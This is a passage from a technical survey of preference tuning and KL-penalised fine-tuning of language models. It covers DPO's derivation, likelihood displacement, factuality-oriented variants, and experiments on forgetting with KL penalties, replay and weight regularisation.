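Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response, which is infeasible. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this with the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a rater prefers response y_c to response y_h depends only on the difference between their rewards:

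P(y_c preferred to y_h) = σ( r(y_c) − r(y_h) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels in the subtraction. The last step replaces π* with the model in training, π, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice:

L = −ln σ( β · m ), with m = ln( π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c) ) − ln( π(y_h) / π_ref(y_h) ).

The margin m is the change in the preferred response's log-probability since the start of training, minus the change in the rejected response's. Training needs no separate reward model and generates no text.

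If β is 1 and the reference model gives both responses the same probability, this is exactly the pairwise loss from the section on contrastive losses. The gradient also has the same form:

∇L = −β · σ(−β · m) · ( ∇ln π(y_c) − ∇ln π(y_h) ).

The weight σ(−β · m) starts training at 0.5 for every pair, because the margin m is zero, and shrinks as m grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can make the model's text degenerate.

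### What β controls

β sets the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model in the reinforcement-learning objective, and in the DPO loss it determines how large a margin m the model needs to fit the raters' choices. Suppose 75 percent of raters prefer the correct answer to the hallucinated one. The loss is then lowest when β · m = ln 3, which means the odds of the correct answer against the hallucinated one are 3^(1/β) times what they were under the reference model. That factor is 3 when β is 1 and 59,049 when β is 0.1.

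If all the raters agree, or each pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no minimum at any value of β. β only affects how quickly the gradient weight shrinks. The weight falls to 0.1 at a margin of 2.2 when β is 1, and at a margin of 22 when β is 0.1. Developers therefore depend partly on a low learning rate and a short training run to limit how much the model changes.

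### Whether DPO keeps the model near the reference

Papers on DPO often state that it keeps the model close to the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of a reference model, and Lambert writes that β sets the KL divergence explicitly. *P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that describe images, makes the stronger claim that DPO can't teach a response the reference model would never give, because the reverse KL would become infinite.

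These statements are true of the optimum π*, but the DPO loss doesn't contain a KL divergence. The reference model contributes only two fixed log-probabilities per pair, which, as Lambert notes, developers can compute once before training. The loss doesn't change if probability moves to a third response. The loss also doesn't prevent the model from learning very unlikely responses. Raising the preferred response's probability from one in a billion to one in a million adds 6.9 to the margin, the same as raising it from 0.001 to 1.

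The derivation guarantees that the model stays close to the reference model only if training reaches the optimum, and *f-PO* (2024) points out that nothing ensures this, especially early in training. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that the guarantee can fail even when DPO learns almost the right rewards on the responses it has seen. Its counterexample has three possible responses, one of which the reference model never gives. DPO slightly underestimates the rewards of the other two, and the leftover probability goes to the third. With β at 0.1 and an error of 0.01 in each reward, the third response gets 9.5 percent of the probability. The reverse KL is then infinite, because the reference model gives that response zero probability. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite but could still be very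 large.

Reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty limits divergence from the reference model more firmly. If rewards lie between −R and R, the reverse KL at the optimum is at most 2R/β, because the penalty for a larger divergence would exceed any possible gain in reward. Song and colleagues therefore added such a penalty to DPO. Their method, HyPO, trains on the usual preference pairs, but also samples unlabelled responses from the current model and uses them to penalise reverse KL. It treats the log ratio on each sampled response as a fixed score, which gives the correct gradient, as explained in the section on KL estimators.

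When Pythia models were trained to summarise online posts, DPO moved them further from the reference model than HyPO did. After one pass through the data, the model with 1.4 billion parameters had a reverse KL from the reference of 44.9 with DPO and 27.1 with HyPO. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 69.0 and 49.0. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the DPO models diverged by an average of at least 0.85 and 1.3 nats per token. HyPO's summaries also won more of the comparisons judged by GPT-4, with 46.4 percent against 42.2 for the smaller model and 50.5 against 44.4 for the larger.

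In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on general chat preferences. They measured the model's general ability on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MT-Bench (conversations scored out of 10).

| Test | Before training | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.68 | 65.82 | 65.74 |
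| GSM8K | 74.91 | 73.62 | 73.84 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.88 | 45.02 | 45.55 |
| MT-Bench | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The explicit penalty prevented most of the drop on MT-Bench but made almost no difference on MMLU, where DPO alone had not lowered the score. Training only four layers probably limited the damage in both cases. Song and colleagues reported divergence only for the summarising models and general ability only for the chat model, so the results don't show whether the smaller divergence preserved more ability.

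An explicit reverse KL penalty still permits large changes in the probability of rare answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which also penalises reverse KL on the model's own unlabelled text, notes that a small divergence doesn't bound the ratio between the two models' probabilities. For example, an answer's probability could rise from less than one in two million to one in a hundred while the reverse KL stays under 0.1 nats, so such a penalty could allow a new fabrication in 1 percent of responses.

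### When the preferred answer also becomes less likely

DPO inherits the pairwise loss's main weakness, that the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. Dividing by the reference probabilities doesn't prevent this, because they stay fixed during training. Several teams observed the problem in 2024, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

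Razin and colleagues tested this in a simple setting where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to output a single token indicating agreement or disagreement. After one pass of supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
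|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and other forms of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, and other forms of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and other forms of "sure" |

Training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made it less likely to say "No" and more likely to say "Yes". Earlier explanations for this kind of fall in the preferred answer's probability were limited model capacity, long responses and conflicts between training examples, but none of these can explain a fall that occurs with one prompt and one-token answers.

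This happens because a model computes its logits by multiplying a hidden vector, which summarises the text so far, by an output vector for each token. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of every other token whose output vector points partly in that direction.

Suppose the two-dimensional output vectors are (2, 1) for Canberra, (2, 2) for Sydney and (1, −1) for Perth. Canberra minus Sydney is (0, −1). Moving the hidden vector one unit in that direction changes the three logits by −1, −2 and +1. Canberra's logit rises relative to Sydney's, which lowers the loss, but both fall relative to Perth's. The vectors for Canberra and Sydney are similar, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, including whatever made Canberra a good answer.

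For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity) from the model's hidden vectors. The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden vectors, minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, each group with a different range of scores. The preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and became more likely in those with the lowest scores.

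Pal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that similarly worded pairs cause the problem, but the number of edits between responses did not predict it in these tests. The tests used general chat data, where the two responses are usually separate texts, so they don't rule out a problem with pairs that differ only in one name.

In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of each model's own responses. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other. Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Training could similarly make a model less likely to state a fact correctly if both responses in a pair state it correctly and differ only in style, although this experiment didn't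 test factual answers.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred and rejected responses also became less likely on held-out test data. Song and colleagues argue that this can be useful, because when neither response in a pair is the best one available, training may correctly shift probability to a better response that the data lacks. This is plausible for essays and summaries. But a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" has only one correct answer, so lowering the probability of "Canberra" is harmless only if that probability moves to another wording of the same answer.

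### Likelihood terms, data filtering and other divergences

Razin and colleagues class DPO-Positive, Pal and colleagues' remedy, among methods that add a supervised term to the DPO loss. The term rewards the model for keeping the preferred response likely. The three-outcome example from the previous section shows how this term and a reverse KL penalty on the same prompt would work when β is 0.1.

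| Result of training | Correct | Hallucinated | Everything else | DPO loss | Loss on the correct answer | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.204 | 0 |
| Collapse | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.968 | 0.585 | 3.507 | 0.561 |
| Improvement | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.608 | 0.799 | 0.113 |

DPO alone gives the collapse a lower loss than the improvement. Adding the ordinary likelihood loss on the correct answer with a weight of 0.01 reverses the order, and a weight of 0.05 gives the collapse a higher loss than no change. With a reverse KL penalty instead, the coefficient must be more than 0.05 to reverse the order and about 0.2 to give the collapse a higher loss than no change. The likelihood loss works at a smaller weight here because it acts directly on the correct answer, but unlike a KL penalty it can't protect facts for which the developer has no correct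 answer.

In the refusal experiment, a supervised term prevented the drop in refusals. Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates by keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Filtering takes only one pass through the data, but discarding 85 percent of the pairs could remove most of the facts from a factual dataset.

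Lambert mentions two later remedies. Cal-DPO adjusts the optimisation, and AlphaPO changes the shape of the reward. He adds that the practical effect of displacement is still not well understood.

Other papers replace the reverse KL in the derivation. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds control over how concentrated the model's probabilities become, and *f-PO* generalises the method to a family of divergences. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) finds that the guarantee for a forward-KL version needs a stronger condition than the reverse-KL guarantee does, because the ratio of the reference model's probability to the tuned model's must stay above some positive constant.

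Changing the divergence doesn't prevent displacement. With forward KL, the optimum given earlier leads to a loss that replaces each log ratio with −π_ref(y)/π(y). In the collapse, the correct answer becomes 10 times less likely and the hallucinated one 100 times less likely. The forward-KL margin is therefore 90, compared with 3.3 for the improvement. With β at 0.1, the loss is 0.0001 for the collapse and 0.540 for the improvement, so the forward-KL version favours the collapse much more strongly than ordinary DPO does. As with reverse KL, the divergence shapes the loss on the two responses but doesn't limit how the probabilities of other responses change.

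### Preference tuning for factual accuracy

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used DPO to reduce false claims without human labels in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 people. For each of 150 medical conditions, they also asked six questions and sampled six answers to each question. GPT-3.5 split every response into separate claims, which they scored in two ways. FactScore checked the claims against Wikipedia. The other method turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a language model and used the share of the most common answer as a measure of confidence. They then paired responses to the same prompt and marked the one with the higher average score as preferred.

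The test covered 59 other people and 50 other conditions. The table gives the average number of claims per response for Llama 2 7B.

| Model | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Then DPO with Wikipedia scores | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| Then DPO with confidence scores | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |
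| Chat version | 19.03 | 6.41 | 9.63 | 5.50 |
| Chat version, then DPO with Wikipedia scores | 19.94 | 4.06 | 9.38 | 5.25 |

When trained with Wikipedia scores, the model made fewer false claims and more true ones, so it didn't improve just by saying less. Training with confidence scores removed almost as many errors from biographies but also some correct claims. These scores also can't identify a false claim that the model makes consistently. Tian and colleagues used FactScore both to choose the training pairs and to measure the result, so they also had people check some of Llama 1's responses. The human ratings improved too, from 58.2 to 84.6 percent correct for biographies.

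The gains were much smaller for the chat model, especially on medical questions. Tian and colleagues found that tuned models wrote in a less conversational style, but their main results include no benchmark of general ability. Testing the models on new people and medical conditions shows whether the training generalises, but doesn't show whether the models still know unrelated facts.

DPO scores whole responses, but a preferred response may contain false sentences and a rejected one may contain true ones. Because a response's log-probability is the sum of its sentences' log-probabilities, ordinary DPO raises the probability of every sentence in the preferred response and lowers that of every sentence in the rejected one. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by leaving the preferred response's false sentences and the rejected response's true sentences out of the loss.

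They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. A separate model, ANAH-v2, labelled the sentences for both training and testing. DPO with masks raised the share of correct sentences from 49.2 to 77.5 percent, compared with 68.4 percent for DPO without masks. The number of correct sentences fell from 461 to 447 without masks and rose to 548 with them, as expected if ordinary DPO penalises true sentences. On FactScore, which was not used in training, the gain from masking was much smaller, from 23.4 to 25.6 percent.

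The results on 183 biographies, a task outside the training data, are less favourable. The FactScore rose from 30.3 to 39.4 percent and the average number of incorrect claims fell by about half, from 31.6 to 15.2, but the average number of correct claims also fell by over a quarter, from 16.8 to 12.2. These tests can't show whether the model had forgotten the missing facts or had only become more reluctant to state them.

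Gu and colleagues also found that training lowered accuracy by ten points, to 39.4 percent, when the model could read a relevant document while writing the preferred responses but not the rejected ones. The tuned model wrote more correct sentences than before, 877, but also wrote 1,347 incorrect ones. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that training on unfamiliar facts encourages hallucination, since the documents probably supplied details that the model didn't know. As in Tian and colleagues' work, the main results measure factual accuracy, not general ability.

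Training on preferred responses can also shorten the model's answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that more factual responses tend to be shorter because they omit false statements, and that a model trained with DPO can exploit this by giving much shorter answers. The paper's DPO baseline used ten sampled responses per prompt and dropped any prompt without a suitable pair, which left 3,700 pairs.

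Another difficulty is that the preferred response in ordinary preference data may be false. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who prefers a confident sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the plain answer "Canberra". Its method, F-DPO, uses GPT-4o-mini to label each response as factual or hallucinated, then swaps the preferred and rejected responses wherever the rater chose a hallucinated response over a factual one. For pairs with one factual and one hallucinated response, it also subtracts a constant λ from the margin m, so the loss becomes −ln σ(β · (m − λ)).

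They built a dataset of 45,000 pairs, set some aside for testing and trained seven models on the rest. The table gives the share of test responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
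| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models, even though each started from its reference model. F-DPO reduced it in six. The exception was Gemma 2 2B, which hallucinated more after F-DPO than before fine-tuning, although Chaduvula and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all models. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge. Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy on TruthfulQA questions with a single correct choice rose from 50.0 to 58.5 percent.

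Chaduvula and colleagues write that the reference model prevents F-DPO from drifting too far, but their choice of λ = 100 makes this less likely. The gradient weight doesn't fall to 0.5, where ordinary DPO starts, until the margin reaches 100. For a response of 500 tokens, this could mean a modest change of 0.2 nats per token, but for a short answer the change is very large. They measured helpfulness, including on AlpacaEval, and report a slight decline for Qwen 3 8B, the model with the largest fall in hallucination. Helpfulness is only part of general ability, and a judge's rating of it doesn't show whether skills such as mathematics survived.

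### Losses without a reference model

Lambert describes two related methods that drop the reference model. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a small penalty to a loss like that of supervised fine-tuning, which pulls the model towards the preferred response. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) keeps a contrast similar to DPO's but averages the log-probabilities of a response's tokens instead of adding them.

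Removing the reference from DPO changes which pairs get the most weight, but not the direction of the gradient for each pair. Suppose the model gives the hallucinated answer a probability of 0.9 and the correct one 0.001. If training raises the correct answer's relative odds a hundredfold, the DPO loss with β at 1 is only 0.01, yet the hallucinated answer is still nine times as likely. Without a reference, the loss would be 2.3, and training would keep raising the correct answer's relative odds. Razin and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2024) showing that DPO can fail to correct a model's ranking of two responses.

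These methods show that a model can learn from preferences without a reference model, but they don't show that it can keep its other knowledge that way. Lambert gives no scores for either method. He advises care with both because they are more sensitive to the learning rate and the scale of the log-probabilities. He considers the starting model and the data far more important than the choice among such losses.

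A developer can also leave the reference model out of the contrast and use it only in a separate KL penalty, as HALVA does. Training with HALVA kept the model closer to its starting point than training with HA-DPO, which uses the reference model only in the contrast.

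## KL penalties in supervised fine-tuning

Developers can add a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning without a contrastive loss or preference pairs, which makes the penalty's own effect easier to measure. The results conflict, ranging from nearly complete protection of known facts to no reliable protection of general skills.

### A direct test on facts

Kaplan and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the penalty protects facts. They sorted short questions with SLiCK and trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. The facts were of four types, such as a country's capital or the language of a book. They then tested the model on other HighlyKnown facts of the same types.

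Training began with one epoch on the known facts alone, so that the model learned the answer format. The team froze a copy at that point as the reference model and went on to train on all 16,000 facts with the loss

L = CE + λ · τ² · KL( reference ‖ tuned ),

where CE is the ordinary loss and the KL is an average over the token positions in each training batch. The temperature τ divides both models' logits before the KL calculation. This is Li and Hoiem's learning without forgetting applied to text, and the paper calls it self-distillation.

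The main experiments use λ = 1 and τ = 0.5. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one, so reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005. The penalty therefore depends mainly on the reference model's most probable answers.

With the penalty, accuracy on the held-out facts ended at 90.8 percent, about 2 points below its peak, whereas it dropped by 15 points under ordinary fine-tuning. The model still learned 93.4 percent of the new facts, compared with 94.6 percent without the penalty.

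The model could learn this much even though the penalty also covered the new facts, because a forward KL with a coefficient of 1 still allows a new one-token answer a probability of about 0.50, as shown earlier, and up to 0.63 at this temperature. No other answer is as probable, so greedy decoding returns the new fact, though random sampling would return something else at least a third of the time.

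The penalty also worked on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Held-out accuracy ended at about 95 percent with the penalty, compared with 85 to 86 percent under ordinary fine-tuning, and was close to the result of training on known facts alone. Accuracy improved even more on MaybeKnown facts, which are less secure. In the 1.5B model, it ended at about 58 percent with the penalty and 43 percent without it. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts did not improve, perhaps because the reference model rarely gives those answers either.

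With the untouched base model as the reference, the tuned model learned new facts more slowly and had the lowest held-out accuracy of all the versions tested. The copy saved after one epoch worked best as the reference, and later copies protected less and less against forgetting, which supports using a lightly adapted reference model. As expected, the tuned model forgot more when λ was 0.1 or 0.5 and learned more slowly when λ was 1.5.

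### Instruction-tuning data

Real training data rarely consists of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also tried the penalty in the instruction-tuning experiment from the first section. Facts appear only in passing in that experiment's dataset, Alpaca. They kept the same penalty settings and also tried training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Held-out facts after training | Change from start | Change from best score in any run |
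|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −2.6 | −7.4 |
| KL penalty | 52.3% | 85.2% | +3.1 | −1.7 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | +4.3 | −0.9 |

The paper emphasises the last column, which makes ordinary fine-tuning look worse than it was. The model trained that way lost only 2.6 points from its own starting accuracy, or about six of the 229 test questions. It is more informative to compare the methods at the end of training, when the model trained with the penalty scored 5.7 points higher, or about 13 questions. Its lead on AlpacaEval is within the noise, since scores on those 200 instructions varied by one or two points between runs.

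### Penalties on weights and frozen layers

A KL penalty limits changes to the model's outputs, while older methods limit changes to its weights. Kaplan and colleagues compared several of these older methods on the 16,000 facts. L2 regularisation penalises the squared distance of the weights from a saved copy. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the same but penalises changes more heavily for weights that seem important for earlier tasks. The table gives each method's result at its best setting.

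| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 towards a saved copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| KL penalty | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Known facts only | 95.8% | not applicable |

The weight-based methods ended with 80 to 84 percent accuracy on known facts, far below the KL penalty. Strengthening them didn't close the gap. A stronger EWC penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9 percent, but the model then learned only 44.4 percent of the new facts. EWC was at some disadvantage because the team had to estimate each weight's importance from a sample of known facts. EWC normally uses the original training data, which the team couldn't access.

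Training only the attention layers preserved known facts better than the penalty did, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. This method needs no reference model and would suit a developer who wants to change only the format of a model's answers. However, the evidence is inconsistent. Kaplan and colleagues write in an appendix that training the whole attention block doesn't prevent forgetting and that only training a single part of it does, but their results for the 1.5B model show the whole block doing slightly better than any single part.

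### Why similar names cause forgetting

To find out what causes the forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had plausible names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a plausible name with pieces of identifiers. They trained on 10,000 invented facts of each kind and measured how similar the invented names were to those of real cities, using the cosine between the base model's internal vectors for them.

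| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Points of held-out accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible names | 0.71 | 10.3 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |

Training on a million new facts lowered the model's score by 39 points when the facts used plausible names and by at most 4 points when they used random identifiers, although the model learned every new fact in both cases. A lack of storage space would not produce this difference, because both sets contain the same number of facts.

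The result also counts against Schulman's idea of a general habit of ungrounded answering, since the model should develop that habit whatever the new names look like. It doesn't rule the idea out, because the model could learn to guess only when a question contains a code-like string. Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with "I don't know" answers fits either explanation, because those answers gave the model no new facts to store.

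Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that links an internal vector k for each subject to an output vector u for its answer. One training step on a new subject with answer a changes the logit of any answer y for an old subject by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩,

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are inner products. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the similarity between the two names' vectors. The analysis simplifies a full network to one linear memory, so it predicts which names cause more forgetting but not how much.

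This account may explain why a KL penalty works better than a limit on the weights. The damage appears as a shift between competing answers, which KL measures directly, whereas an L2 penalty treats all weight changes of the same size alike. Another experiment supports this explanation. Restricting the KL to the reference model's 76 most probable tokens at each position shrank the drop caused by 10,000 plausible names from about 10 points to 3, the same as using the full vocabulary. With 76 random tokens, the drop stayed at about 10 points.

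### A KL penalty with replay

Replay, another way to limit forgetting, mixes text like the model's earlier training data into the new data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) tests it with and without a KL penalty. Developers of open models rarely publish their pre-training data, so the team used passages from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, and called the method approximate replay.

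The experiments used instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples of each of five writing tasks, such as simplifying a passage or writing a headline. The penalty was a reverse KL from the starting model, computed on the training examples. Forgetting is the average drop in score across six benchmarks, which cover common sense, coding, instruction following, academic knowledge and misconceptions. Task gain is the rise in BERTScore, which measures similarity to the reference answers and was about 81 before training. All results are averages over seven runs.

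| Replay passages per example | KL coefficient | Forgetting, 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | Average forgetting | Average task gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.3 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 20.9 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
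| 1 | 0.001 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Without replay or a penalty, larger models forgot more. The 14B model fell from 68.3 to 47.4, below the 1.5B model's score before fine-tuning. LoRA added trainable parameters equal to less than half a percent of the model's size, but training so few parameters evidently doesn't prevent forgetting on its own.

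With a coefficient of 0.001, the KL penalty roughly halved the forgetting without reducing the task gain. A coefficient of 0.01 removed most of the forgetting but also over a quarter of the gain. At 0.1, the model forgot little but also learned little of the task.

One replay passage per example cut forgetting by about two thirds. Replay and the weakest penalty together reduced it from 15.4 to 2.8 points, close to the 2.9 expected if their effects were independent. Three passages per example lowered it to 2.0, and seven gave no additional benefit.

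With LoRA, the KL penalty needs one extra pass through the model with the adapter switched off, but no second copy of the weights. Replaying one passage per training example doubles the training computation.

These results reflect general ability more than factual knowledge. Only two of the six benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, depend mainly on knowing facts, and Riemer and colleagues average their scores with those of the other four.

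### A negative result

*Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same direction of KL at the same three coefficients and reached the opposite conclusion. The paper compared a KL penalty and other alternatives with its own method, subspace tuning. This method splits each weight matrix into directions ranked by how strongly they affect the matrix's output, freezes the top 99 percent and trains the rest.

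The comparison used full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The training data were reasoning traces for either science questions or FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The penalty was a reverse KL from the original model on the response tokens. In the table, GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice academic tests, HumanEval tests coding and IFEval tests instruction following.

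| Training data | KL coefficient | Trained task | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58.1 | 59.7 | 94.4 | 92.1 | 85.8 | 78.0 |
| FinQA | 0 | 73.4 | 10.1 | 13.4 | 41.8 | 24.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| FinQA | 0.001 | 73.4 | 7.6 | 14.2 | 43.5 | 24.4 | 26.4 | 23.2 |
| FinQA | 0.01 | 71.3 | 7.1 | 13.2 | 42.0 | 17.7 | 26.6 | 21.3 |
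| FinQA | 0.1 | 66.0 | 13.6 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Science | 0.001 | 81.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 55.1 | 62.5 |
| Science | 0.01 | 79.7 | 46.5 | 55.0 | 93.5 | 50.6 | 55.1 | 60.1 |
| Science | 0.1 | 75.9 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 51.9 | 64.3 |

On FinQA, no KL coefficient preserved more general ability than training without a penalty. The strongest penalty reduced both the trained skill and the average score on the other tests. This is surprising because a strong enough penalty should keep the model near its starting point and so preserve most of its abilities. Unstable training at that setting may be the cause, but Chavan and colleagues don't identify one.

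The science results are weaker evidence because they don't include a run with a penalty coefficient of zero. In a separate evaluation, where the original model scored 81.0 instead of 78.0, ordinary fine-tuning on science data lowered the average by 25.5 points. The three penalised models lost between 13.7 and 17.9 points. The two evaluations aren't directly comparable, but the penalty may have helped on science.

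With subspace tuning, the model learned the financial task without losing its other skills. It scored 73.0 percent on FinQA, the trained task, and averaged 82.3 on the five general tests, where the original model averaged 81.0 in the same evaluation. Restricting the weights can therefore work well if the restriction limits the direction of the changes. However, unlike the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, this one did not test whether the model could learn thousands of new facts.

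### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in almost every choice that could affect the penalty.

| | Kaplan and colleagues | Riemer and colleagues | Chavan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL direction | Forward | Reverse | Reverse |
| Coefficient | 1 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Reference model | Copy after one epoch on known facts | Starting model | Starting model |
| Reference samples | Training batch, half of it known facts | Training examples | Responses in the training examples |
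| Trained parameters | All | LoRA adapters | All |
| Training text | Short answers | Short writing tasks | Long reasoning traces |
| Outcome | Held-out facts | Six benchmarks | Five benchmarks |

Forward KL may have worked for facts because of its direction, but direction can't explain why the two experiments that used reverse KL got conflicting results.

The coefficients are also less comparable than they look. Suppose the reference model gives a target token a probability of 0.001. With reverse KL and a coefficient of 0.1, the loss is lowest when the tuned model gives that token a probability of 0.97. With a coefficient of 0.01, the best probability is practically 1. With forward KL and a coefficient of 1, it is about 0.50. By this measure, Kaplan and colleagues used a far stronger penalty than the other two teams.

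Yet a coefficient of 0.01 clearly changed Riemer and colleagues' results. One possible reason is how the software combines the KL values of individual tokens. Summing them over a 50-token response, as HALVA does, gives a penalty 50 times as strong as averaging them. Kaplan and colleagues state that they average, while the formulas in the other two papers don't show which method was used.

All three teams computed the KL on training text, but that text varied in its relevance to the test. In the factual experiment, half of each batch concerned known facts of the same types as the held-out ones, so the penalty directly protected answers much like those in the test. Financial reasoning traces contain little code, so a penalty on them protects coding only through shared weights. The writing tasks had the same limitation, but the penalty still worked there.

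Adapters may have helped in that case. LoRA limits how the weights can change, which could make it harder for training to alter the outputs on other text while keeping them similar on the training text. The shorter responses and smaller datasets may matter just as much, since training on long reasoning traces from another model can make a model's outputs much less like its usual text.

The measures of forgetting also capture different kinds of damage. After training on FinQA, Qwen3-8B scored 10.1 percent on GPQA. A model that had only lost its knowledge should still score near 25 percent by guessing among the four options, so many of Qwen3-8B's responses probably contained no usable answer. Chavan and colleagues observed that fine-tuned models often stopped producing working code or following the requested format. A KL penalty might keep Canberra as the model's top-ranked answer for the capital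 of Australia without preventing these failures.

All three teams varied the coefficient, and Kaplan and colleagues also varied the reference model. None of the studies compared here isolates the effect of the KL direction, the reference samples, using adapters, or measuring facts rather than skills.

### A theory of regularisation and replay

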